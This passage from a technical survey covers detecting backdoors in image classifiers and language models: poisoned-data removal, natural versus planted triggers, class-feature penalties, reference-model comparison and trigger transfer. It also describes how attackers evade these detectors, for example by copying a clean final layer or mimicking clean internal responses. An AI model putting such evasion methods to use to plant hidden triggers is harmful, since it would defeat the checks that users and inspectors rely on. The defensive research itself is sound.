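For example, if the margin on triggered pictures rises from −4 with no poisoned pictures to 6 with 500, each poisoned picture adds 0.02 on average. Now let $p$ be the number of training pictures with the trigger feature $\phi_p$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the training set that each network sees. The assumption is that, for some gap $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta$$

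for every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ pictures.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the algorithm looks for a group of pictures that behave as if they shared a strong one. For each CIFAR-10 experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets, which took about a day on 16 graphics cards. From the results they estimated a weight $w_{zj}$, the amount that training picture $j$ adds to the margin on picture $z$. For a group $G$ of $p$ pictures out of $n$, the strength of the shared feature is approximately

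$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}w_{zj} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}w_{zj}\right).$$

This value is large when the pictures in the group help one another much more than other pictures help them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the gap $\delta$ is wide enough compared with the error in the weights, the poisoned pictures are the group with the highest value.

The defender doesn't know $p$, so the algorithm tries ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so for each size the algorithm starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps pictures in and out as long as the value rises. Pictures that often end up in the final groups get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and trains a new network on the rest.

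### How well the assumption held

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones. They estimated the trigger's strength for each picture and checked whether poisoned pictures ranked above clean ones. In seven experiments, a random poisoned picture outranked a random clean one at least 97% of the time.

In the remaining experiment, the figure was only 61%. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, so a random half of the training set already contained enough poisoned pictures to teach the network the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was therefore close to zero. When the subsets were 30% of the training set instead of 50%, the figure rose to 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

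The algorithm worked well as a repair. Attack success rates ranged from 16% to 99% before removal and retraining, and all eight were below 4% afterwards. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing method, which assumes that poisoned pictures don't help a network classify clean ones, did slightly better on six attacks and reduced accuracy less. On the other two, in which the poisoned pictures had correct labels, it left success rates of 10% and 26%.

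The results are less informative about false detections, because every training set in the experiments contained a backdoor. The algorithm removes a fixed share of the data whether or not there was an attack. In the false-label attacks with 1.5% poison, it removed about 5,000 pictures when only 750 were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the removed pictures were clean.

### When a legitimate feature is the strongest

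Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that an effective attack must raise the margin on triggered pictures from low to high, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere. This shows that the trigger is strong for some number of poisoned pictures, but not that every natural feature is weaker or that the steep rise occurs where the algorithm measures it.

A rare dog breed is an example of a strong natural feature. Adding a few pictures of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it, while adding more pictures with sky or grass has little effect. Suppose a training set has 500 nearly identical pictures of one breed, which form their own class, and 500 poisoned pictures. Without the dog pictures, the network never learns to name the breed, so its margin on them starts low. As dog pictures are added, the margin can rise as steeply as it does for a trigger. CIFAR-10 is a mild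 test because each of its classes has 5,000 varied pictures.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would itself be a more effective trigger, so a defender has no reason to flag the backdoor instead. This is a good answer for the tennis ball or the coloured patch, but it is less convincing for the dog, because their definition of strength doesn't require a feature to override anything. The dog may fill the whole picture, and removing pictures of it from the training set would only stop the classifier from recognising the breed.

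Which feature is strongest also depends on the measure. *BAN* (2024), which looks for backdoor features inside a trained network, finds that they are more prominent for Bpp than for simple patch attacks. Bpp is the colour-reduction attack that MM-BD missed at 1% poison. *BAN* and the MM-BD retest used differently trained models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a trigger that is prominent inside the network need not produce an unusually large margin.

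### Whether origin should matter

Tao and colleagues argue that defenders should treat every exploitable trigger as a vulnerability. They compare these triggers to flaws in ordinary software, which an attacker can exploit whether a programmer introduced them deliberately or by mistake. An attacker needs only the model and a few pictures to exploit a natural backdoor.

They also warn that natural triggers can take forms that no known attack uses. To demonstrate this, they searched for triggers that slightly change an image's frequencies (how rapidly brightness varies across the picture) and found them in 20 normally trained models, with an average success rate of 89.4%. A user who worried only about planted backdoors would ignore such weaknesses.

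In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues argue for keeping the distinction between planted and natural backdoors. They think it is unfair to blame a developer for natural backdoors between similar classes. They would reject a model with a planted backdoor but keep using one with natural backdoors, with some caution. They also suggest that developers publish how similar a model's classes are, so that users know which mistakes to expect.

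Liu and colleagues expect a planted backdoor to be easier to remove than a natural one because the classifier's response to the trigger has no basis in the real classes. Further training can hardly remove a natural backdoor between two truly similar classes, but better data can correct one that comes from a biased dataset.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Someone deciding whether a stop-sign classifier is safe needs to know how easily a sticker can fool it, whether or not the weakness was planted. Its origin does matter to someone deciding whether to trust the supplier again. If it was planted, at least one person already knows the trigger, and whoever planted it may have tampered with other models.

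The skin-lesion classifier is dangerous even though nobody attacked it, because a doctor who put a calibration patch beside a malignant lesion could accidentally cause a missed cancer. A clinic that discovers the response to the patch should stop using the classifier immediately, even if nobody yet knows how the response arose. Nobody should accuse the developer until there is evidence about the training data.

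## Comparing a suspected trigger with the class's own features

An inspector can check whether a suspected trigger works through features that the target class normally uses, although the weights don't show who put the trigger there. For example, a junco's beak makes a picture look more like a junco, but a patch of noise that makes the classifier answer "truck" has nothing to do with trucks. The inspector can start with a few clean pictures of each class, which show what the network responds to when it recognises that class.

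Liu and colleagues use such pictures to examine a trigger that another detector has already found. Yang and colleagues use them to change the search for large margins so that a class's normal features no longer contribute to that search.

### Exchanging features between two classes

*EX-RAY* uses a method called symmetric feature differencing, which starts after a detector such as ABS finds a patch that makes the network classify pictures of one class as another, for example frogs as trucks. The method records the output of every neuron in a late layer, once for a picture of a frog and once for a picture of a truck. It then searches for the smallest set of neurons whose values can be swapped between the two pictures so that the network classifies the frog as a truck and the truck as a frog.

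The program describes this set by a mask $M$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. At 1 the two pictures swap values completely, at 0 they keep their own, and in between the values mix. If $a_F$ and $a_T$ are the layer's outputs for the frog and the truck, and $h$ is the rest of the network, the mask must satisfy

$$h\big((1-M)\odot a_F + M\odot a_T\big) = \text{truck}, \qquad h\big((1-M)\odot a_T + M\odot a_F\big) = \text{frog},$$

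where $\odot$ means multiplying neuron by neuron. The search starts with every entry at 1, which exchanges everything and therefore works. Over 400 steps, it makes the mask as small as it can while keeping both conditions true. To cover more than one picture of each class, it pairs frogs and trucks at random and fits a single mask to all the pairs.

A second mask compares clean frogs with the same frogs carrying the patch. The first mask, $M_1$, shows how frogs differ from trucks, and the second, $M_2$, shows what the patch changes. Liu and colleagues call the trigger natural if the overlap is more than 80% of the smaller mask:

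$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > 0.8 \times \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big).$$

The masks can be unreliable when there are few pictures, so a trigger also counts as natural if each mask works in place of the other on more than 80% of the pictures. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, the model passes.

In the three-feature classifier from the margin test, a source example is (1, 0, 0) and a target example is (0, 1, 0), so turning either into the other means swapping the first two features. The trigger changes only the third, so the masks don't overlap and the test classifies the trigger as planted. If the classes are instead horses and zebras and the third feature is stripes, a horse is (1, 0, 0) and a zebra can be (1, 0, 1). They differ only in the feature that the trigger adds, so the masks are identical and the test classifies the trigger as natural.

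The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can make a classifier label a frog as a truck either by adding truck features or by suppressing frog features. In one clean TrojAI model, ABS found a trigger that clearly resembled the target sign's symbol. The two masks shared just one neuron when Liu and colleagues required only that source pictures be classified as the target, but many when they also required the reverse.

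### What the comparison gains and loses

A simpler test would measure how far the network's average internal values for triggered pictures are from those for real pictures of the target class. This distance should be smaller for a natural trigger than for a planted one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, however, it was 0.74 for the clean model with the two octagonal signs and 0.59 for a model with a planted polygon trigger. The measure counts every neuron, including many that don't help to tell the two classes apart. Keeping only the neurons most important for recognising the pictures gave nearly equal distances, 0.21 and 0.22. A neuron that detects octagons, for example, would be kept because it is important for recognising both signs, even though it doesn't help to distinguish them.

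The table shows the team's results from applying symmetric differencing to the triggers that ABS had found. The first number in each pair is for ABS alone, and the second is for ABS with symmetric differencing.

| Models and trigger | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| TrojAI round 2, photo filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
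| TrojAI round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 3, photo filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| TrojAI round 4, photo filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

The comparison removed 78% to 100% of the false detections, but also up to 30% of the correct ones. For the round 2 polygons, the share of clean models flagged fell from 39% to 3%, and the share of backdoors found fell from 92% to 72%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed backdoor would do. Raw distance did worse on the same models, keeping 188 correct detections and 93 false ones, though it did just as well on the few ImageNet models.

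The choice of layer affects both how many false detections remain and how many backdoors are found. For the round 2 polygons, comparing features in the last convolutional layer left 6 false detections and found 141 backdoors, while using a middle layer left 54 false detections and found 215 backdoors. The team used the second-to-last convolutional layer for these polygons, which gave the best overall accuracy.

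Settings that suit one collection of models may fail on another. The TrojAI competition offers a check on this, because competitors didn't know which of the models used for scoring were backdoored. Adding the comparison to ABS raised the probability that a backdoored model scored as more suspicious than a clean one from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

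The method also makes it more practical to search for large triggers, which otherwise turn up in nearly every clean model. In one attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the trigger combined a car and an airplane, and the target class was "bird". With a size limit loose enough to find this trigger, ABS flagged all 20 clean classifiers. The comparison reduced that number to 4, and all 5 backdoored classifiers remained flagged. One reconstructed trigger contained wheels, which birds don't have.

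Liu and colleagues describe two failures that follow from the method. In the clean model whose two signs had similar symbols, the trigger resembled neither sign, so the test classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the target sign differed from the source sign mainly in having a red border instead of a white one, so the test classified the trigger as natural and missed the attack.

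### Taking the class's features out of the search

Symmetric differencing can't be applied to MM-BD, because MM-BD doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Yang and colleagues developed class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) partly so that MM-BD could use clean pictures. Like MM-BD, CSO searches for a large margin, but it penalises inputs that resemble the class's own features. An ordinary class should then lose most of its margin, while a backdoor's target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger.

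They motivate the method with a linear classifier and a detector that maximises the logit. Suppose the weights of each ordinary class $k$ are a sum of its own training examples $x_i^{(k)}$, with coefficients $\gamma_i^{(k)}$ that are never negative. The target class $t$ also has a contribution from a poisoned example $b$:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i^{(k)} x_i^{(k)}, \qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i^{(t)} x_i^{(t)} + \alpha b.$$

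The detector searches all inputs of length 1 for the largest logit. If we restrict the search to inputs at right angles to every clean training example of the class, an ordinary class's logit is always zero, because its weights are a linear combination of those examples. The target class's weights also contain $\alpha b$, so its largest logit is $\lVert b_\perp\rVert$, where $b_\perp$ is the part of $\alpha b$ at right angles to the clean examples.

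We can apply the same restriction to margins in the earlier example, including the "frog" class that misled the margin test.

| Class | Weights | Clean example | Maximum margin | Maximum margin without the class's own feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Target | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Frog | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 |

The restricted search names the right class instead of "frog", because the only margin left comes from the trigger.

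It also distinguishes zebras from a backdoor, which the original margin test can't do. If the third feature is stripes, the clean zebra pictures include (1, 0, 1, 0). Because features can't be negative here, an input at right angles to this picture has neither a horse's outline nor stripes, so the zebra class also falls to zero. The weights are the same in both cases, so the inspector can learn that stripes belong to the class only from the clean pictures.

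The drop to exactly zero depends on the assumption that a class's weights contain only its own examples. Ordinary training also pushes the weights away from examples of other classes, as in Mor and Carmon's formula for imbalanced data, which subtracts the average over all classes. So an input that is the opposite of a frog could still raise the "truck" logit. For a real classifier, it is safer to expect the clean classes' margins to shrink than to fall to zero.

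### The mask and the penalty

A post-training inspector doesn't have the training examples, and the features that matter are inside the network. Yang and colleagues therefore work with the output of the last convolutional layer, $a(x)$, for ten clean pictures of each class. Some of this output has little to do with the class, such as the background of the picture. To separate the two, the program learns a mask $v_k$ for each class $k$, again with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature:

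$$\min_{v_k}\sum_{x}\Big[L_k\big(v_k\odot a(x)\big) - L_k\big((1-v_k)\odot a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_k$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct answer $k$. The first term rewards a mask that keeps enough for the network to recognise the class. The second rewards a mask if the network cannot recognise the class from what the mask leaves out.

The penalty for an input $z$ is its average cosine similarity to the masked features of the ten pictures:

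$$C_k(z) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(a(z),\ v_k\odot a(x)\big)\Big).$$

A cosine of 1 means that two sets of features point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Negative values count as zero, so the search gains nothing by making the input the opposite of a truck. The search then maximises

$$\text{margin}_k(z) - \lambda\, C_k(z),$$

with $\lambda = 400$ in the experiments. The penalty only steers the search. The detection statistic is still the margin, and the outlier test is the same as in MM-BD.

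Both refinements improve backdoor detection. Using one mask for all classes instead of one per class lowered the detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 88% for the noise patch, and from 70% to 36% for the version with mixed labels. Counting negative cosines lowered the two rates to 70% and 32%. Neither change made false detections more common.

### Results before and after the penalty

The next table compares MM-BD without and with the penalty, as percentages of 50 runs on ten models each. In the mixed-label attacks, the trigger also appears on correctly labelled pictures of other classes. The TinyImageNet experiments used 40 classes and a "single pixel" trigger made of four pixels.

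| | CIFAR-10, one source class | GTSRB, seven source classes | TinyImageNet, seven source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models passed | 86 → 96 | 76 → 86 | 78 → 88 |
| Noise patch | 66 → 96 | 70 → 92 | 96 → 100 |
| Chessboard pattern | 32 → 78 | 18 → 80 | 18 → 68 |
| Single pixel | 68 → 100 | 72 → 96 | 60 → 88 |
| Blended patch | 52 → 84 | 52 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Noise patch, mixed labels | 40 → 70 | 40 → 58 | 60 → 66 |
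| Chessboard pattern, mixed labels | 0 → 66 | 10 → 44 | 0 → 30 |
| Single pixel, mixed labels | 20 → 94 | 38 → 68 | 30 → 68 |
| Blended patch, mixed labels | 12 → 78 | 68 → 92 | 46 → 80 |

Detection improved in every row, often by a lot. False detections and missed backdoors both became rarer, even though symmetric differencing normally reduces the first and increases the second. Both can fall together because strong natural features cause both kinds of error.

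There is less evidence on false detections than on attacks. On CIFAR-10, the pass rate rose from 86% to 96%, a difference of five runs out of 50. Each model accounts for five runs, so a single model could be responsible. The pass rate rose by the same amount on the other two datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but there were only 30 clean models in total.

The penalty also helped some detectors less than others. With Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, detection improved for most attacks, but the share of clean runs passed fell from 72% to 70%.

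Three attacks remained hard to find on CIFAR-10 with one source class. The detection rate rose from 0% to 20% for a slight warping of lines, from 10% to 48% for a trigger that varies with the picture, and from 0% to 36% for Bpp, which reduces the range of colours. Detection also depended on the type of network. For the noise patch in a vision transformer, the rate rose from 42% to 78%, but only from 0% to 20% with mixed labels.

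The clean pictures don't have to be perfect, but one per class is too few. With one picture, only 70% of clean runs passed, fewer than without the penalty. With five, 92% passed. When the sample has only one truck, the search can still reach a large margin through natural truck features that this truck lacks. Even with ten pictures, a class with rare subtypes could cause the same problem. If "truck" includes fire engines and the sample has none, a fire engine's features look foreign to the class.

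When Yang and colleagues gave 30% of the clean pictures a wrong label, the detection rate for the noise patch fell only from 96% to 90%, and blurring the pictures made no difference. They report these checks only for backdoored models, so the effect on false detections is unknown.

### Words that belong to a class

For text, the inspector can read the suspicious features. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models that choose from a fixed set of answers. In its main example, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker adds "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labels them positive. The phrase then makes the model call every negative test review positive.

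A search for this trigger also finds words of praise. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective", "adept" and "Handy" were near the top, while the trigger, "seriously", came 830th. A clean model responded in the same way to words such as "loves" and "masterpiece", so almost any model appears to have a very powerful trigger.

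The search has to exclude words of praise, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to respond to them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that "magnificent" naturally suggests a positive review, so a model that relies on it hasn't really made a mistake. An attacker would also avoid the word because it looks odd in a negative review.

A fixed list of banned words doesn't solve the problem, because few subjects have a complete one and a strict list can also remove the trigger. In the poisoned model, "seriously" alone gave "positive" a probability of at least 98%, so a rule that bans every word that gives a class a high probability would probably ban this part of the trigger.

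The penalty in *CSO-LLM* depends on the direction in which a word moves the network's internal state. Let $\varphi(x)$ be this state for a negative review $x$, $\varphi(x+z)$ the state after adding the candidate trigger $z$, and $\varphi(x')$ the state for a positive review. The penalty is the average, over all such pairs of reviews, of

$$\cos\big(\varphi(x+z)-\varphi(x),\ \varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big).$$

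The penalty is large if the word makes the model's internal representation of a negative review resemble that of a positive one. Computing it doesn't require a list of positive words. With the penalty, "Effective" dropped from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, and two tasks (judging film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics). The search flagged 76 of 80 clean models without the penalty and 5 with it. With the penalty, it also found 6 to 10 of the ten backdoored models in each setting, along with the right target class. The full search took about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes and flagged 10 of the 80 clean models, but it can't recover the trigger's words.

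The same approach works when the model writes free text, provided the inspector knows which property to examine. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made a model write long summaries when the user had asked for short ones. A plain search for words that lengthen the answer found "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", words any good model should respond to. The search flagged 66 of 80 clean models. Penalising words that move the model's internal state from "tersely" towards "verbosely" reduced these false detections to 13.

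### Triggers made of the target's own features

All these methods should struggle when a planted trigger uses the same features as the target class. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains two of the weak cases. The table shows the average cosine similarity to the target class's masked features in the last convolutional layer.

| Trigger | Other classes, clean | Other classes, with trigger | Real pictures of the target class |
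|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Varies with the picture | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The noise patch makes a picture slightly less like the target class inside the network, even though the network assigns it to that class. Bpp makes the picture much more like the target class, so a penalty on the target's features removes much of what Bpp contributes to the margin. This explanation doesn't cover warping, which hardly changes the similarity.

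The first column also shows that ordinary classes share features. Dogs, cats and horses all have eyes and legs, so suppressing the features of "dog" also suppresses some features of "cat". This overlap did not prevent detection of the noise patch, which relies on a feature that none of the animals have.

Yang and colleagues also attacked their own detection method with a trigger made from a dog's face. The target class was "dog", and each poisoned picture showed another animal or a vehicle with a different piece of the face blended in. At the strongest setting, the triggered pictures had a similarity of 0.64 to the target's features, compared with 0.67 for real dogs. The method still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs. The pieces all came from one face, so the network may have learned that particular face as well as the general features of dogs.

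Attacks that control the training interfered more with detection. One trains the network to make its internal response to triggered pictures indistinguishable from its response to clean ones. MM-BD detected none of these backdoors without the penalty and 40% with it. Liu and colleagues trained a network to give triggered pictures the same internal averages as the target class. When this training was strong enough to lower accuracy from 89% to 82%, their test still detected the backdoored model but also flagged 13 of 20 clean models.

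In language models, the full search in *CSO-LLM* found all ten backdoors triggered by "magnificent" but none of the ten triggered by "fabulous magnificent". In models poisoned with the second trigger, other positive words, such as "excellent" and "delightful", also made the models classify negative reviews as positive, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". Such a model behaves much like a clean one that relies too heavily on positive words, and there may be no good way to tell the two apart from their weights.

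### The accidental sticker

The coloured patches that misled the skin-lesion classifier entered the training data by accident, but these methods may well report them as an attack because they have no natural connection with benign lesions.

The result would depend on where the inspector's clean pictures came from. About 46% of the benign pictures in the public collection contain patches, so a random ten would almost certainly include a few. The mask for "benign" would then probably include the patch among the class's own features, and the penalty would suppress it. If the inspector instead took ten new photographs without patches, the patch would not be among those features, and the same classifier could fail the test. This is a prediction from how the methods work, since neither team tested a model with an accidental shortcut.

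These tests therefore come closest to defining a backdoor by its departure from real data. They check whether the network responds to something that the reference pictures don't show, without considering the history of the training data. An inspector shouldn't take the reference pictures from the model's publisher, because if they contained the attacker's trigger, the method could wrongly treat it as a normal feature.

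Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe a related attack that uses whole objects. They removed one class from the list of possible answers and labelled all its training pictures as another class. For example, a classifier with no "ship" class might learn to label ships as trucks. To detect the attack, they search for an input that the network classifies with confidence even though the input's features don't resemble those of any known class.

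On CIFAR-10, a model with a hidden class received a more suspicious score than a clean one with probability 0.89, compared with 0.58 for MM-BD. The images the search produced often revealed the hidden class, with cross shapes for airplanes and triangular sails for ships. But the search would find the same sails if a developer had labeled the ships "truck" by mistake.

### Whether the penalty removes the effect of imbalance

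Neither team trained clean classifiers on increasingly imbalanced data to see whether its method prevents the resulting false detections. There are theoretical reasons both to hope that the methods would prevent them and to doubt it.

In Mor and Carmon's linear model, with ten truck pictures for every picture of each other class, the maximum margin of "truck" is 3.0 times that of another class. The excess comes from the sum of all the truck pictures. If the search could use only inputs at right angles to every training picture of the class, this sum would contribute nothing. The ratio would fall to 0.95, and "truck" would no longer stand out.

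An inspector with ten pictures can't impose that restriction. In this model, any two pictures of trucks are almost unrelated, so avoiding ten new ones hardly affects the sum of thousands of others, and most of the excess margin would remain. Pictures of real trucks have much more in common, so the penalty should be more effective on them, but experiments are needed to measure how much more.

The penalty also leaves the biases in place, because restricting features cannot remove a constant that the network adds to a class's logit. A shift of 2.3 is small next to margins of 10. If the penalty shrinks the other margins to 3, the same shift stands out, so the penalty could cause a false detection.

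The share of clean runs that passed rose by ten points on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Since CIFAR-10 is balanced, there is no sign that the penalty helps more when classes are imbalanced. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment with a growing number of truck pictures, but with the penalty switched on, would test this directly.

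## Evidence from clean models, training data and repair

The tests so far need only the suspect model and a few clean pictures. Sometimes an inspector also has other models trained for the same task, the training data, or permission to modify the model and see what changes. The table shows what to expect from each kind of evidence under the three explanations for a class that stands out.

| Evidence | Planted backdoor | Non-malicious overfitting | Strong natural feature |
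|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models for the same task | They lack the anomaly | They share it if their data and training settings match | They share it |
| The suspected trigger, tried on unrelated models | It fails | It usually fails | It works |
| The training data | One pattern recurs with one label, often a wrong one | Class sizes are very uneven, or the pictures are too similar | The feature really belongs to the class |
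| Repair aimed at the trigger | It works at little cost | The imbalance remains | It costs accuracy or fails |

### Comparing a model with honestly trained ones

MM-BD compares the margin for "truck" with the margins for "frog" and "cat" inside one model, which works only if clean classes have roughly similar margins. With honestly trained reference models, an inspector can compare the margin for "truck" across models. If the reference models also have an unusually large margin for "truck", a backdoor is no longer needed to explain the suspect model's margin.

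*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a comparison for a consumer protection authority. The authority poses as an ordinary customer, gives a training company a dataset and exact instructions, and inspects the model that comes back. Parallel hardware and rounding make every training run slightly different, so even an honest company could not return an exact copy of the authority's own model. The authority therefore has to find out how much honest runs differ.

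The study trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones. The clean models differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The backdoors are "semantic", which means the attacker adds pictures of something unrelated instead of using a patch. For one model, the "horse" class also contained pictures of fruit and vegetables.

To measure the distance $d$ between two models, the authority runs both on the same pictures and calculates the cosine distance between their logits for each picture. In the version that worked best, $d$ is the standard deviation of these values. The score of a suspect model $\theta$ is its median distance to the clean reference models $\theta_i$:

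$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\, d(\theta, \theta_i).$$

A high score means that the model is unlike the clean ones. The authority sets the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models according to Youden's index,

$$J = \text{share of backdoored models flagged} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1.$$

The score is 1 for perfect separation and averages 0 for guessing. With one mistake in each group of 14, it is 13/14 + 13/14 − 1, or about 0.86.

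Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models against the rest. With ordinary test pictures, $J$ was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. It rose to 1.00 on both when the authority asked for moderate adversarial training. It was only 0.43 for dog breeds and 0.50 for faces, though other inputs raised these results to 0.79 and 0.71. No single choice of inputs was best for every dataset. The team chose its distance measure after comparing many on the same models, so the results are probably a little too high. Even a perfect result on 14 clean models is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 19%.

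Tests that need no reference models did much worse on these backdoors. The symmetric differencing test from *EX-RAY* reached a $J$ of at most 0.21 on Imagenette, which could arise by chance with 28 models.

Berta and colleagues also tested clean models on pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the models assigned far more of them to some classes than to others. Backdoored classes often received many such pictures too, including ones unrelated to the backdoor. A class that receives many of these pictures may therefore be normal for the task, and only comparison with the reference models can show whether it is.

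A company that knows the test can try to defeat it by training a backdoored model to imitate a clean one on clean pictures. In a mixed test that included such models, $J$ was 0.39 with ordinary test pictures. It was 0.68 with images generated from the suspect model to bring out a hidden class. (For the model with fruit among its horses, these images looked like fruit.)

The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. It also can't be used on a service built on the company's private data, because the authority needs that data to train its reference models. The authority inspects a model made to order, so a clean result is only weak evidence about a model that the company trained for somebody else.

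### Thresholds depend on the training recipe

The scanner in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* examines only a model's final layer, which takes about a millisecond. It calculates up to 62 numbers for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias, and combines them into one score per class. These scores form the model's profile, and the scanner flags the model if the cosine similarity between its profile and the average profile of clean models is too low. If a common class has a large bias in all the clean models, the average profile includes it, so this shared imbalance need not cause a false alarm.

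The scanner's most accurate version falsely flagged 2 of 210 clean models (0.95%) in a small benchmark and 16 of 382 (4.19%) in the full one. It found 97% of the backdoored models in both. The paper's abstract gives only the 0.95% false alarm rate. In the full benchmark, the scanner flagged 9 of 126 clean CIFAR-10 models but only 1 of 150 clean models trained on German traffic signs.

These rates depend on careful tuning. The researchers trained another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to set a separate threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture. They also retuned MM-BD and two other detectors because the published thresholds didn't suit the new combinations. When they changed only the backdoored models used for tuning, the scanner's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.4% to 7.1%. All the models for a given dataset were trained with the same learning rate and number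 of passes through the data, so the benchmark doesn't test how the detectors perform on clean models trained differently.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector that subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's and compares the result with the differences between pairs of clean models. A lower learning rate was enough to cause false alarms. The two clean language models trained at a quarter of the usual rate scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. They had moved less far from their shared starting point, which probably made their differences from the reference look unlike those between two ordinary clean models.

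Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size cut the false alarms from 2 of 6 clean models to none, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The experiments used small language models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to image classifiers.

Rescaling corrects for how far the weights moved, but training recipes differ in other ways. Berta and colleagues warn that a company could fail their test simply by training for fewer passes over the data than agreed. They don't consider this a serious flaw, because the customer would not have received what they ordered, but it would be one if the authority then accused the company of planting a backdoor.

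An inspector can reduce this risk by varying how the reference models are trained. For the downloaded classifier with the large "truck" margin, the inspector could train some clean models for longer, some at other learning rates and some on data with many more trucks than other classes. If one of these models reproduces the margin, its training setup is a possible innocent explanation that the inspector can check with the publisher.

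Sometimes other people's models can serve as references. In a further experiment, the final-layer scanner was run on 18 backdoored models mixed with the 382 clean ones, without any labelled examples. It compared models for the same task with one another and flagged the outliers. It found all 18 and falsely flagged one clean model. On a public download site, however, models for the same task rarely share a training recipe, so clean models trained with unusual settings could also be outliers.

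An attacker can evade this scanner by copying the final layer of a clean model and training only the layers before it. The scanner then detected 12% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the backdoored traffic-sign models. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and attack success by 8 to 9 points.

### Trying the trigger on other models

An inspector can paste a trigger reconstructed by a detector into pictures and show them to models from other developers. A natural feature such as a junco's beak should lead many models that have learned to recognise juncos to predict "junco", while a patch of noise that an attacker taught to one model should have no effect on the others. The other models can have different lists of classes, as long as each list includes the target class and at least one source class.

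There is good evidence that natural triggers often transfer between models. Most of the triggers Tao and colleagues found also worked on other CIFAR-10 classifiers. But each trigger had to fool three models at once during the search, which favours triggers that transfer, and a trigger reconstructed from one suspect model may transfer less well. Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers can transfer between code models if the models share training data or an architecture, or if one has learned from the other's outputs. Some of their triggers did not transfer.

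When Berta and colleagues tested planted backdoors, the backdoored CIFAR-10 models put about 90% of the attackers' pictures into the target class, while clean models did so no more often than chance. The experiment's design partly explains this result. For each target class, the team had excluded the category that clean models most often mistook for it, because that category was the closest thing to a natural backdoor.

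Tao and colleagues tested only whether natural triggers transfer, while Berta and colleagues tested only planted ones. A direct test would be to reconstruct triggers from both clean and backdoored models and try them all on the same independent classifiers. Without that test, an inspector can't say how much transfer is enough to clear a model.

A planted trigger may also work on another developer's model if both developers downloaded the same poisoned pictures, or if one trained a model to copy the other's. Testing a trigger on other models is therefore weak evidence unless those models were trained on separately collected data. An attacker can also choose an object that already works as a natural trigger, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet classifiers.

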